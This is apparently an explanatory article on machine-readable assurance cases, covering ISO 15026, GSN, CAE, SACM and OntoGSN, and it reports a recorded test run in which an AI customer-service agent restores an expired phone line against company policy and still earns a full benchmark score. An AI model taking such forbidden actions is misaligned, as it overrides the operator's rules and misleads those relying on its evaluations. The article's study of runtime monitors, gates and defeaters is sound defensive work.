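# Machine-readable assurance cases: linking requirements, evidence and the actions of AI agents

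## What an assurance case contains and what a machine can read in it

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets stated requirements in a stated setting. When the requirement is safety, engineers call it a safety case. The practice is widespread in rail, road vehicles, nuclear power, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). These cases have mostly been read by people, such as regulators, customers and independent assessors. Researchers now also write them for AI systems, including AI agents, which are language models that act through tools. Each time a developer changes an agent's model, prompt or tools, part of the argument can stop being valid. A machine-readable assurance case is one that software can help keep up to date by finding the claims that a change affects, fetching the evidence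 and testing what it can.

The safety case developed largely in British industry. According to John Rushby's 2015 report for SRI, a research institute in California, designers in nuclear power wrote safety cases from the 1950s. The argument became a separate part of the case in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system. Engineers had no good way to fit computers into the old narrative, so they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the goals. After an explosion killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the inquiry recommended safety cases built around goals, which leave operators to show how they meet them. For years people wrote the argument as running prose. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid studied industrial safety cases in 1995 and found that, even as experts, they always had to annotate and cross-reference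 the text to extract the argument.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is the international standard for the structure of assurance cases. Its current edition (ISO, 2022) defines an assurance case as an auditable product that uses tangible evidence to make "a convincing and sound argument" for a claim within a stated context. ISO takes "sound" from logic, where an argument is valid if true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. Working assurance cases seldom meet this definition because their arguments are inductive, which means, as the SRI report explains, that the premises strongly support the conclusion without proving it. For example, nobody can test every path through even a moderately large program. Assessors also have no agreed way to measure how strong the support is. ISO also asks for claims that hold to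 specified levels of confidence, so its definition looks more like an ideal than a minimum requirement.

A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that needs support; Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example. A requirement is a condition that the system must meet, such as "Do not restore expired lines", and the corresponding claim is that the system meets it: "the agent never restores an expired line". Evidence is whatever an author offers in support of a claim, such as a test result, a proof or a log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. ISO builds it out of inferences, each of which derives one claim from a list of premises under a specified context.

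ISO lays all this out much as a programmer would define a data type. An assurance case is a record with three fields:

- a main field, which holds the top claim together with its support
- an evidence field, which holds a set of evidence items
- a report field, which holds a narrative introduction

Each evidence item is a record containing the artefact, the scope within which the evidence applies, the evidence's uncertainty (including how credible the source is and how accurate the measurement is) and its assumptions. Every identifier must refer unambiguously to one thing.

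ISO requires no particular notation or way of storing the data, so this structure is not a file format, although it resembles a data type. ISO also places no requirements on the quality of the contents. A program that checks conformity therefore checks only the structure, and a case with weak evidence can pass.

ISO expects an assurance case to be maintained as the system, its use or its environment changes, through to the last stage of the system's life. However, the companion volume of terms, which ISO (2025) reissued in December 2025, does not cover the assurance of a service "being operated and managed on an ongoing basis", which fairly describes an AI customer-service agent.

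### Two notations

Most assurance case diagrams use one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the more common, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) can express nearly the same things with fewer symbols.

| GSN element | Drawn as | What it holds | Nearest thing in CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, as a full sentence | Claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning between a goal and its supporting goals | Argument |
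| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | A definition or document that fixes the scope | Text inside the claim |
| Assumption | Oval with an A | A statement left without support on purpose | A kind of claim |
| Justification | Oval with a J | A reason for stating a goal or choosing a strategy | Side-claim, roughly |

GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its designers drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument and on methods that derive software requirements from goals. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, publishes the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines the notation. This is the third version, after editions in 2011 and 2018. The standard allows two kinds of link. "Supported by" runs from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution,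 and from a strategy to a goal. "In context of" runs from a goal or a strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. The standard forbids loops, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly.

The links have a definite meaning. When a goal points to two supporting goals, the author asserts that the two together are enough to establish it, and when a goal points to a solution, that the evidence is enough. SCSC warns that using GSN to make these assertions does not establish the truth of the argument.

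CAE comes from Adelard, a London consultancy. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop) credits the nuclear industry with a major influence on how engineers assure computer systems. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop, 1998) set out an early form of Adelard's method. The firm later added building blocks, which are standard kinds of argument step. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026) lists five: decomposition splits a claim into parts, substitution replaces it with a claim about an equivalent object, concretion makes it more precise, calculation or proof derives it, and evidence incorporation supports it directly with evidence.

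*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies CAE to an AI system. Each decomposition needs a side-claim explaining why the parts adequately justify the whole, unless the parts logically imply it. The notation also allows defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Whoever writes the case is supposed to explain how it deals with each defeater. The 2021 edition of GSN added symbols for recording such doubts.

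Some gaps in the notations matter little to people but a good deal to software. GSN lets an author connect a goal to its supporting goals without giving a strategy. The SRI report treats this as shorthand for some default strategy, and points out that different readers may assume different defaults. The context symbol is a worse problem. If a goal about a control system has the context "control system definition", this could be a claim that the system in operation matches the definition, extra information, or an explanation of what "control system" refers to. Engineers can quickly agree on which is meant, but someone has to specify the meaning before a program can use it.

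### A phone line restored against policy

In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) examined 456 published recordings of an AI agent handling telecom customer service. The recordings come from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model from February 2025, so the recordings are a poor guide to how often current agents fail, but they are still useful for seeing how a failure can go unnoticed.

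A recording of this kind is a trace, the ordered record of one run's messages, tool calls and results. (*AgentLTL* (2026) defines a trace more narrowly, as a finite sequence of tool calls, each with a tool name, arguments, a result and a position.) The company's policy forbids the agent from restoring a line whose contract has ended. In run b183c7f2, the agent looks up line L1002 at steps 9 and 10. The record lists the line as suspended, with a contract end date of 2025-01-31. Steps 14 to 27 deal with an overdue bill, which the customer pays. At step 28 the agent calls `resume_line`, and the line comes back into service. At step 37 the agent hands the customer over to a human colleague.

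The run scored 1.0, the maximum, because the benchmark's scoring program required only that the hand-over happen. Huang's rule checker found the same breach in 30 runs, including run b183c7f2.

Suppose the company wants to argue that the agent never restores an expired line. A small GSN argument for this might look like the following illustration, which does not come from Huang's paper or any published case.

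```
G1  The agent never restores an expired line
 |    in context of  C1  The tested deployment
 |    in context of  J1  Company policy forbids such restorations
 |
 +-- supported by  S1  Argue over reading the record, then acting on it
      |    in context of  A1  The record shows every contract that has ended
      |
      +-- supported by  G2  The agent reads a line's record
      |    |                before it restores the line
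      |    +-- supported by  Sn1  Logs of the test runs
      |
      +-- supported by  G3  After reading that a contract has ended,
           |                the agent does not restore the line
           +-- supported by  Sn2  Benchmark scores of the test runs
```

The reasoning from G2 and G3 to G1 is valid. If the agent always reads the record first, the record shows every ended contract, and the agent never restores a line after reading that its contract has ended, then it never restores an expired line. The run is also consistent with G2, since the agent read L1002's record well before step 28.

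Run b183c7f2 breaks the link from G3 to Sn2, which is the claim that the benchmark scores are enough to establish G3. The run earned full marks even though the agent did exactly what G3 rules out. More full scores would not help, because the scoring program did not check restorations. The company could repair the link by replacing the scores with the logs, but the logs show the forbidden restoration, so the repaired argument would refute G3 and leave G1 false. An author who had recorded defeaters might have caught the problem early by writing down that a run can earn full marks and still contain a forbidden restoration.

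Two of the side boxes, C1 and A1, are more important than they seem. C1 specifies a deployment, which Huang defines as one exact combination of model and settings, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment. Changing any of these may change how the agent behaves, so evidence about one deployment does not automatically apply to the next. A1 covers the difference between the contract's true state and what the company's records show. The agent sees only the records, which can be out of date.

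### Four levels of machine-readability

How much of this trouble a program could detect depends on the form in which the company keeps its argument.

The lowest level is a picture. *Tool support for assurance case development* (2022) says a graphical argument can serve as "a visual index" into the reasoning and evidence of a safety case. People can use that index, but ordinary software reads an exported image only as pixels. A language model that accepts images may well transcribe the boxes, but somebody then has to check the transcription.

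Next comes a file with typed elements. *Syntax in YAML*, the documentation of a GSN tool, describes such a file in YAML, a plain-text data format. The lower right of the diagram would look like this (again an illustration):

```
G3:
  text: After reading that a contract has ended, the agent does not restore the line
  supportedBy: [Sn2]
Sn2:
  text: Benchmark scores of the test runs
```

The prefixes mark G3 as a goal and Sn2 as a solution. A program can now reject a goal that supports itself, a link from a solution back to a goal, or a reference to an element that does not exist. The rules for such checks make up a metamodel, which defines the kinds of element a model may contain and how they may connect. GSN has a metamodel, but CAE had no official one when *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) supplied a metamodel based on SACM, the Object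 Management Group's standard for storing and exchanging assurance cases.

Typed files have existed for years, but tools have done little reasoning with them. By 2015, Adelard's editor ASCE could export a whole case as structured data, but according to the SRI report, the tool itself seemed not to interpret the argument. The faulty link in the example passes every check at this level because GSN permits a goal to point to a solution.

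A third level adds links that resolve to real evidence. The YAML format allows each element a web address, and Adelard describes the usual evidence node in CAE as a summary that links to the full report. Software can follow such a link, fetch the item and detect whether it has changed. Provenance, a record of what produced an item, from what inputs, when, and on whose behalf, helps with this. An attestation goes further, as a signed statement about an item that identifies it by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the item does. With both, a program could warn the company that its benchmark scores came from an older model than the one now answering customers.

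It could not warn the company about run b183c7f2, because the link resolves, the file is genuine, and the score is 1.0. The scope field in the ISO record for an evidence item could state the missing fact, that the score covers only the hand-over. But as long as that fact is written as an English sentence, someone has to read it and compare it with G3.

At the fourth level the claim itself has a meaning that software can test. Huang writes the policy rule as a formula:

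$$\varphi_7 = \mathbf{G}\,\forall \ell\,\bigl(e(\ell) \Rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg \mathrm{Exec}(\mathrm{resume}(\ell))\bigr)$$

Here ℓ stands for any phone line in the run, and **G** means "at this step and every later one". The term e(ℓ) is true once a returned record has shown an ended contract for the line, and Exec(resume(ℓ)) is true at a step that executes the call to restore the line. The formula means that once a record has shown that a line's contract has ended, no step restores that line. A program can check the formula against the trace. In this run, e(L1002) is true by step 10 and the restoration executes at step 28, so the formula is false, and the program can report the line and both steps without using the score.

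Software can apply the same rule earlier. A runtime monitor, which checks a running system's events against a requirement, would have raised an alarm at step 28. A gate, which checks a proposed action and refuses it if it breaks a rule, would have blocked the call.

Formulas of this sort deal with events. An ontology similarly gives machine-readable definitions of concepts, their relations and the rules for drawing inferences from them. If an ontology defines an expired line as one whose contract end date has passed, software can classify L1002 as expired from its record, even if nobody has labelled it that way.

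Many claims will never reach the fourth level. Adelard's examples include "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation", and there is no formula for "adequately". Even when a claim can be translated, the translation loses some of the meaning. The formula above concerns recorded contracts, so an agent working from a stale record can restore an expired line and still satisfy it. One case may well mix the levels, with a testable rule under one goal and a scanned report under the next.

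### Five views of what to encode

There are roughly five views on where the effort should go. Supporters of a common exchange standard want the whole argument in one metamodel, so that any tool can open any case. Others want to express arguments in ontologies and logic, so that a program can work out which claims fail when a piece of evidence does. A more modest proposal is to give each item of evidence a signed record of its origin, whatever form the argument takes. People who test AI agents would centre the case on the trace and the rules, monitors and gates that apply to it. Others hold that a case exists to convince a reader, so careful prose and clear diagrams should come first, especially now that language models can read them too. An engineer can combine these approaches. For example, a SACM file could hold the diagram above, link to signed logs and include Huang's formula beside G3.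 People disagree about whether tools can exchange such a file without losing meaning, whether monitoring can keep a claim like G1 current after the deployment changes, and whether many separate results, each about one rule or one set of tests, ever support a claim about the whole system.

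## One exchange standard for the whole argument

A supplier usually writes an assurance case, a customer's engineers question it, and a regulator or independent assessor decides whether to accept it, often using different software. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is intended to let all of them open the same file, containing the claims, the links between them, the meanings of the words in the claims, and a description of how the evidence was produced.

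Part of their case is that a shared format requires fewer converters. If ten tools each have their own format, they need ninety one-way converters for every tool to exchange cases with every other. With one shared format, each tool needs an importer and an exporter, which makes twenty. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a 2019 paper by Ran Wei, Tim Kelly and three colleagues at the University of York, lists five editors whose makers had each defined their own metamodel for GSN, so a case written in one might not open properly in another.

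Putting everything in one model also lets a program check the links between the argument, its definitions and its evidence. Claim G3 in the telecom example is that the agent does not restore a line after reading that its contract has ended. The definition of an ended contract depends on a field in the billing system, and the evidence comes from test runs of one deployment. If the company keeps the argument in a diagram, the definitions in a glossary and the runs in a test database, a program has no reliable way to match a box in the diagram to a database entry. In a SACM file, the reference is a typed element, so a program can follow it and report if its target is missing.

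SACM's publisher, the Object Management Group (OMG), is a non-profit consortium that maintains many of the computer industry's modelling standards. According to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2018), encoding an argument does not imply that the argument is complete, valid or correct. The file records what its author asserts, and someone else still has to judge the argument.

### How two metamodels became one

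In mid-2010 OMG had two separate metamodels, one for evidence and one for arguments. Version 1.0 of SACM, which OMG formally released in January 2013, put both in one container and left them largely unchanged. The metamodels overlapped and used different terms, so a task force drafted a proper merger at a meeting in Berlin that summer. The changes were too big for a minor release, and version 1.1, in 2015, was mostly a clean-up.

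Version 2.0 introduced the redesign in March 2018. The task force started from the Berlin draft and borrowed ways of modelling evidence from OPENCOSS, a European research project on safety certification for cars, aircraft and railways. It wanted closer support for the ISO standard and for GSN, one set of terms for both halves, and templates that people with little experience of assurance cases could reuse.

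Version 2.0 had no graphical notation, and Selviandro (2021) set out to fill that gap in *Metamodel-driven development of an assurance case notation*. OMG had added a notation by version 2.2. Version 2.3 added a UML profile in October 2023. UML (Unified Modeling Language) is a widely used language for software design diagrams, and a profile is a set of labels that lets an ordinary UML tool store the elements of another language. The newest version is the 2.4 beta, which OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) dates to September 2026. OMG publishes betas for information only, so a tool that claims conformance still has to follow 2.3.

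### Packages, interfaces and bindings

The outermost container in a SACM file is an assurance case package. It holds argument packages (claims and the links between them), terminology packages (the words the case uses) and artifact packages (descriptions of the evidence). It can also hold further assurance case packages, so the case for a system can contain the cases for its components. Conforming tools import and export the whole package as XMI, an XML format for models.

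A package can have interfaces. OMG compares an interface to a public header file in programming, which declares what other code may use and hides the rest. A binding joins two or more packages by citing elements of each and adding any argument needed to connect them.

Wei, Kelly and colleagues show this with the European Train Control System, which has equipment on board the train and beside the track. Each set of equipment has its own assurance case, which exposes only its top claim through an interface. A third package binds the two cases by citing their exposed claims to support its own claim that the whole system is safe. Wei and colleagues warn that sound arguments about the parts do not guarantee the safety of the whole, because the parts may depend on each other in subtle ways. SACM can record those dependencies, but the people who write each case have to find them.

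The phone company could use a binding to support its assumption A1, that the record shows every contract that has ended. Whoever writes the agent's case may know little about billing. Suppose the supplier of the billing system has its own case, which includes the claim that the record shows an ended contract within an hour of its ending. The supplier could expose that claim and keep the rest private, and the company could bind it to A1. Comparing the two would also show that A1 is false as worded, because the record can be up to an hour late.

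### Evidence, words and templates

In SACM, an artifact is any distinguishable unit of data, such as a report, a log or a plan. An author can record the activity that produced the artifact, the technique behind that activity, the participants (people, organisations or tools), the resource (the actual file and its location) and events such as the artifact's creation or revocation. Named relationships connect these elements. The author asserts all of this information, and nothing in the metamodel proves that it is true.

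An author can list evidence that does not exist yet. In OMG's example, a supplier agrees with a certifier to maintain a hazard log. The file lists the log as an abstract artifact, which becomes concrete once somebody creates it. A phone company could promise a regulator a monthly log of restored lines in the same way.

A claim in SACM can hold several versions of its wording, each with a language tag, and OMG specifies that all the versions have the same meaning. The versions could be in English and German, for example, but Wei, Kelly and colleagues consider it more important that one can be in a formal language. An engineer can then read the sentence while a program reads the formula. SACM does not provide an interpreter for the formula, so a tool that does not know the language treats it as plain text, and only someone who understands both versions can confirm that they agree.

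The words in a claim can also be linked to outside sources, because a term in a terminology package may hold an external reference, such as one to a concept in an ontology or an entry in another model. In "Hazard H1 is sufficiently mitigated", the York paper treats "H1" as a term that refers to one entry in a hazard log, "Hazard" as a category, and "sufficiently mitigated" as an expression, meaning a stock phrase that recurs across cases. If an engineer deletes H1 from the log, a tool that follows the reference can find each claim that still mentions it.

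Templates work with implementation constraints, which are conditions that an abstract element must satisfy before it becomes a concrete one. The phone company's policy contains many rules besides the one about expired lines, and most of them probably deserve a claim of the same shape. The company could write one abstract claim, "The agent complies with rule R", and attach a query in OCL, OMG's language for rules and queries over models:

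```
Policy.rules->select(r | r.status = 'active')
```

A tool that can run the query could then produce one claim for every active rule. SACM does not prescribe a language for the constraint. It can also be written in plain English, but then a person has to produce the claims.

### What an assertion can declare

Every claim in version 2.0 carries one of six declarations, which tell a reader or a program how the author regards it.

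| Declaration | What it means | Example from the telecom case |
|---|---|---|
| asserted | The author puts the claim forward and owes it support (the default) | G1, that the agent never restores an expired line |
| needsSupport | The claim still lacks argument or evidence | A1, if the company is waiting for the billing supplier's case |
| assumed | The author takes the claim as true and deliberately offers no support | A1, as the original diagram has it |
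| axiomatic | The author declares the claim true without need of argument | J1, that company policy forbids such restorations |
| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has overturned the claim | G3, after run b183c7f2 |
| asCited | The claim takes its state from another claim that it cites | The company's citation of the billing supplier's claim |

With these declarations, a program can list every unsupported claim in a large case, or every assumption, without understanding any of the sentences.

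Links carry the same declarations. In SACM, the author asserts that a piece of evidence supports a claim, and that assertion may be false. An author can therefore mark a link as defeated without changing the claim or the evidence, or attach a further claim about how far to trust the link.

### The phone line as SACM elements

The listing below encodes G3, the policy rule behind it, the trace of run b183c7f2 and the test that produced the trace. It is shortened for illustration; the XMI version would be much longer.

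```
AssuranceCasePackage TelecomAgent

  TerminologyPackage Words
    Term "ended contract"
      externalReference     billing-schema#contract_end_date

  ArtifactPackage Evidence
    Artifact PolicyRule     "Do not restore expired lines"
    Artifact Score          Benchmark score of run b183c7f2: 1.0
    Artifact Trace          Messages and tool calls of run b183c7f2
      Property              "L1002 restored at step 28; ended contract
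                             on record by step 10"
    Activity TestRun        Simulated customer call b183c7f2
    Participant Deployment  The tested model, prompt, policy and tools
    Technique RuleCheck     Test of the formula against the trace
    ArtifactAssetRelationship "produced by"     Trace -> TestRun
    ArtifactAssetRelationship "carried out by"  TestRun -> Deployment
    ArtifactAssetRelationship "checked with"    Trace -> RuleCheck

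  ArgumentPackage Argument
    Claim G3                declaration: defeated
      content [English]     After reading that a contract has ended,
                            the agent does not restore the line
      content [logic]       G forall l (e(l) => G not Exec(resume(l)))
    ArtifactReference       toRule, toScore, toTrace
    AssertedContext         toRule  -> G3
    AssertedEvidence        toScore -> G3   declaration: defeated
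    AssertedEvidence        toTrace -> G3   isCounter: true
```

The last two lines record most of what went wrong in the example. The score once supported G3, but that link now has the state "defeated" because the scoring program never checked restorations. The flag `isCounter` marks the trace as evidence against G3. A program can follow the references from G3 to the trace, then to the test run, and then to the deployment that the company tested.

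OMG defines the declaration "defeated" but not a procedure for setting it, so an outside program, like Huang's rule checker, or a person still has to decide when it applies and write it into the file.

SACM 2.0 also has no element for a tool call. OMG reserves events for what happens to an artifact, such as its creation or modification, and not for what happens inside it. Step 28 therefore appears only in the text of a property, and another program would have to extract it from an English phrase. SACM can record which trace bears on which claim, but the part of the trace that a formula can test remains in the log file.

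### What version 2.4 is for

OMG describes the 2.4 beta as a metamodel with a UML profile and a graphical notation, which let systems-engineering tools include assurance cases. Systems engineers already keep models of components, interfaces and requirements in such tools, and an assurance case kept in a separate editor tends to become inconsistent with those models. The profile dates from version 2.3. Robert Martin of MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, requested it in OMG's *UML profile for SACM* (2022). In its reply, OMG added that the GSN team could narrow the profile into one for GSN.

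The task force's drafts for 2.4 take this further. OMG's aims for them include letting other modelling languages embed SACM, letting SACM models refer to elements of other models, and basing SACM on the same foundations as SysML 2, the current version of the main modelling language for systems engineers. If the phone company's engineers had a model of the deployment in which the permission to call `resume_line` was an element, G3 could refer directly to that permission. An engineer about to widen the permission could then see which claim the change might affect.

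OMG's *Annex G*, a draft appendix on moving from 2.3 to 2.4, cuts the six declarations to three: axiomatic, assumed and asserted. Under the old scheme, a claim can have only one declaration, so if someone refutes an assumption, the author has to replace "assumed" with "defeated", and the file no longer shows that the claim was ever an assumption. The draft makes defeat a separate property, which any part of an argument can have and which an author can leave blank while the matter is undecided. It also lets constraints apply to any element, where 2.0 allowed them only on abstract ones, and lets an artifact refer to part of a document, such as step 28 of a trace.

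The drafts also deal with disagreement, whereas version 2.0 expressly left out evaluation of an argument by a separate party. OMG's draft chapter *SACM Argumentation Metamodel* lets several assessors each attach an assessment to the same case, replace or delete elements in their own version of it, and record gaps. An assessor who marks a claim as defeated can state whether the verdict comes from opinion, from the logic of the argument or from a rule. For G3, it would come from a rule, which the file could identify. The draft makes assessments optional, so one conforming tool may be able to read them while another cannot.

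### What SACM adds to GSN and CAE

Wei, Kelly and colleagues list seven features that SACM has and that GSN and CAE either lack or handle less well:

- finer-grained modules
- text in several languages, including formal ones
- a controlled vocabulary
- claims about how far to trust an argument
- counter-arguments
- links from evidence to the actual artifact
- automatic completion of templates

They describe themselves as the originators of GSN and the principal contributors to SACM. Few people could know both languages better, but they are also recommending their newer work over their older work. They compared what the languages can express but did not test whether engineers find more faults or work faster with SACM.

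Parts of the list are now out of date. In 2019, GSN and CAE had no specific means of expressing counter-arguments, but both can now record defeaters, GSN since its 2021 edition. Other entries were differences of degree from the start. GSN already had templates and modules, with contracts to join the modules, and researchers had proposed an extension for arguing about confidence.

At least one GSN tool has narrowed the gap on evidence by allowing web addresses in its YAML files. But an address alone lacks the details in an artifact package, such as who ran the test and by what method. In 2019, SACM had a place for the rules behind the automatic templates, but the York team still listed tool support for running them as future work.

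The strongest remaining additions are probably the controlled vocabulary, the formal text beside the prose, and the description of evidence. Diagram notations never had these, which makes sense because nobody needs to draw them. SACM 2.0 had no graphical notation. Wei, Kelly and colleagues admit that building a SACM model without one is tedious and error-prone, and they advise engineers to draw the argument in GSN and convert it with software. They wrote such a converter, as well as an editor called ACME in which the user draws the argument in GSN and fills in the evidence and vocabulary as SACM elements.

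### ACCESS: a case for an underwater vehicle

*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses this machinery in a method, also called ACCESS, for developing a safety-critical system around its assurance case, so that the case grows along with the design. The method is meant to reduce the work of keeping a case up to date when its requirements, designs, safety analyses and test results come from different tools. The paper cites an earlier study of practitioners, which found that people mostly trace the effects of changes by hand, sometimes with no traceability information.

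The example is an autonomous underwater vehicle with a software safety controller. The engineers write safety requirements and an argument that the vehicle meets them. They model the controller in RoboChart, a graphical language for robot software whose diagrams have an exact mathematical meaning, so other programs can prove properties of the model. The engineers need to refer to this model and the proofs in their argument.

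SACM connects the argument to the engineering models through artifact elements, which record each model's location and format, and implementation constraints, which hold validation rules for the models. When someone evaluates the case, an extended version of ACME follows the references and runs the rules, so it checks the argument and its supporting material together. Where the evidence is a proof, ACME calls Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, as a background service. The tool can also translate the case into Isabelle to check its logic, using a version of SACM called Isabelle/SACM. When an engineer changes a model, the tool works out which parts of the case the change affects. Wei, Foster and colleagues also describe how to evaluate the case against data from the vehicle while it operates.

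The same arrangement would suit the phone company. A rule checker would replace Isabelle, and the constraint on the trace would be Huang's formula. If someone edited the agent's prompt, the tool could list the claims whose evidence came from the old prompt. The main difference is that a proof about a controller model covers all its behaviours, whereas a rule check on a trace covers only one conversation.

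ACCESS shows that people can build such a system but gives less evidence about whether they would choose to. The tool is a prototype, the method has been tried in one case study, and Wei and Kelly, who helped to write SACM, also co-wrote the paper. About six years after SACM 2.0, they remarked that SACM had the concepts for a complete model-based assurance case but that no existing approach or tool achieved one.

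### Adoption

There is little evidence about adoption, and much of it is old. Jose Luis de la Vara's 2014 paper *Current and Necessary Insights into SACM* reviewed 28 publications that had analysed, implemented or discussed the standard. Fifteen only mentioned a possible connection with SACM or suggested investigating one. Just one contained a realistic and fairly detailed example. OMG's own document had two small examples, about an industrial press and Bluetooth security.

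The editor CertWare had implemented SACM by then, and several others reportedly supported it at least in part. De la Vara could not tell whether their support was complete, and it seemed to follow an outdated version. The researchers interested in SACM were a small group, and people connected with OPENCOSS, including de la Vara, contributed to 12 of the 22 publications on safety.

Five years later, tool support still lagged behind the standard. Wei, Kelly and colleagues found that all five editors they named claimed to support SACM 1.0, which the 2018 redesign had replaced. Adelard's ASCE also claimed to support 2.0, although its published mapping still referred to the old elements. The York team could cite one substantial use of SACM by another project. DEIS, a European research project on connected physical systems such as trains and cars, built its own exchange format on SACM, but some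 of the York team worked on DEIS too.

The organisations behind the 2.4 beta include MITRE, Carnegie Mellon University, the defence company Northrop Grumman, the University of York and Sparx Systems, which sells a UML modelling tool. Sparx's involvement may matter more than the number of organisations, because engineers are more likely to try SACM inside a tool they already own. Adelard and Lockheed Martin, which both helped to submit version 2.0, are no longer listed. A company can help to write a standard without using it. De la Vara made a similar point in 2014, when five companies had contributed to SACM but it was still unclear whether industry wanted it.

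## Arguments that software can reason over

When someone marks claim G3 as defeated in a SACM file, SACM has no rule for what should happen to G1, which depends on G3. Somebody has to notice the connection and update G1. This is quick in a case with a few claims, but people will probably miss some of these connections in a case with hundreds of claims about a system that changes every week. Some engineers therefore want software to draw conclusions from the argument as well as store it.

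In *Assurance Cases as Knowledge Graphs*, Castillo-Effen (2024) argues for assurance cases that software can reason over. Castillo-Effen works at Lockheed Martin but gives a personal view. Today's cases are mostly natural language in graphical editors, and they go out of date as the system changes, which Castillo-Effen calls "assurance rot". Castillo-Effen would replace them with "digital assurance cases" that machines can use, and would use separate tools to produce evidence, build the argument, evaluate it and present it.

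In the talk's example, the claim that a system is secure has two subclaims. The one about passing security tests cites a test report, but the one about strong encryption has no evidence yet. Software can determine with two one-line queries that the evidence is incomplete and that the encryption claim is the one to work on. A person could see this in a diagram with three boxes, but the same queries also work when there are three thousand. Castillo-Effen wants to store such cases as knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, partly because companies already keep requirements, tests and software versions as linked records.

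Software can reason about an assurance case's argument by using an ontology to determine which claims depend on which, and what else fails if one claim fails. It can also reason about the system itself, using formal proof to establish whether a mathematical model of the system satisfies a requirement.

### An ontology of GSN

An ontology stores facts as triples, each made up of a subject, a predicate and an object. Part of the telecom argument would look like this:

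```
:G3    rdf:type           gsn:Goal
:G3    gsn:supportedBy    :Sn2
:Sn2   rdf:type           gsn:Solution
:S1    gsn:inContextOf    :A1
:A1    rdf:type           gsn:Assumption
```

The terms that start with `gsn:` come from an ontology called OntoGSN. Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025), in *OntoGSN*, built it from version 3 of the GSN standard, and anyone can download it. It uses three languages that work with triples:

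- OWL (Web Ontology Language) defines classes, such as goals and solutions, and the properties that can connect them.
- SWRL (Semantic Web Rule Language) adds if-then rules.
- SPARQL is a query language, which plays the part that SQL plays for ordinary databases.

A program called a reasoner applies the definitions and rules to the triples and derives new ones. For example, OntoGSN makes solutions and contexts subclasses of "artefact reference", because both point to something outside the argument. A reasoner can therefore use the triple that makes Sn2 a solution to derive another that makes it an artefact reference.

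Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues translated the standard sentence by sentence. They turned its concepts and permitted connections into classes and properties, and its conditions, which usually contain "must" or "should", into logical statements. Because translation involves interpretation, they went through the whole document three times and listed each sentence beside its translation and the reason for it so that reviewers could object.

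The result has 468 OWL assertions and 58 SWRL rules. The basic notation accounts for 152 of the assertions, reusable argument patterns for 107, modules for 87, defeaters for 42 and arguments about confidence for 34. The other 46 are metadata and similar housekeeping.

### What follows from a false assumption

One of the SWRL rules deals with assumptions. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
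Assumption(?a) ^ valid(?a, false) ^ inContextOf(?b, ?a)  ->  valid(?b, false)
```

If *a* is an invalid assumption and *b* is in the context of *a*, then *b* is invalid too. In the telecom case, A1 is the assumption that the record shows every ended contract. Suppose an engineer marks A1 as invalid because the record can be up to an hour late. S1, the reasoning step from G2 and G3 to G1, is in the context of A1, so the rule marks S1 as invalid. A similar rule for "supported by" links would then mark G1 as invalid, so the software could find everything that depends on A1 after the engineer changes that one value.

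OntoGSN distinguishes an element that is invalid, meaning unsound, from one that is untrue. Under its parallel rule for truth, anything in the context of an untrue assumption is also untrue. That seems too strong, because if A1 is false, the company has lost its argument for G1, but the agent may still never have restored an expired line. It would be safer to read the mark on G1 as "no longer supported".

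Falsity spreads through the graph in this way, but truth does not. S1 is sound only if A1 holds:

$$\mathrm{valid}(S1) \Rightarrow \mathrm{valid}(A1), \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \neg\,\mathrm{valid}(A1) \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{valid}(S1)$$

The first formula does not allow anyone to infer S1 from A1, because S1 also needs other things. An argument needs all its premises to hold, so one failed premise is enough to break it. If one true premise were enough to complete it, a correct billing record would establish G1 even though run b183c7f2 contains a forbidden restoration.

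Most assurance arguments are inductive, so software also could not safely conclude that a claim is true once everything under it is true. For example, G3 was false even though the benchmark score was genuine.

Users can still choose to mark elements as true because connected elements are true. One of OntoGSN's sample tasks for an auditor is to take a valid benchmark dataset and mark the elements connected to it as valid. If the phone company did this with its benchmark, it would mark G3 as valid because the benchmark is valid. That would repeat the original mistake as quickly as the database could be updated.

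SWRL rules can add conclusions but cannot withdraw them. If the company speeds up its billing system and restores A1, the software has to discard the marks it derived earlier and run the rules again.

### Which goals lack a solution

An engineer might also want to know which of the lowest-level goals have no evidence. A SPARQL query for the telecom case could be:

```
SELECT ?g WHERE {
  ?g a gsn:Goal .
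  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?g gsn:supportedBy+ ?lower . ?lower a gsn:Goal }
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?g gsn:supportedBy  ?s .     ?s a gsn:Solution }
}
```

The second line selects every goal. The third removes any goal that has another goal beneath it; the plus sign means "follow one or more links". This removes G1 and leaves G2 and G3. The fourth line removes goals that have a solution.

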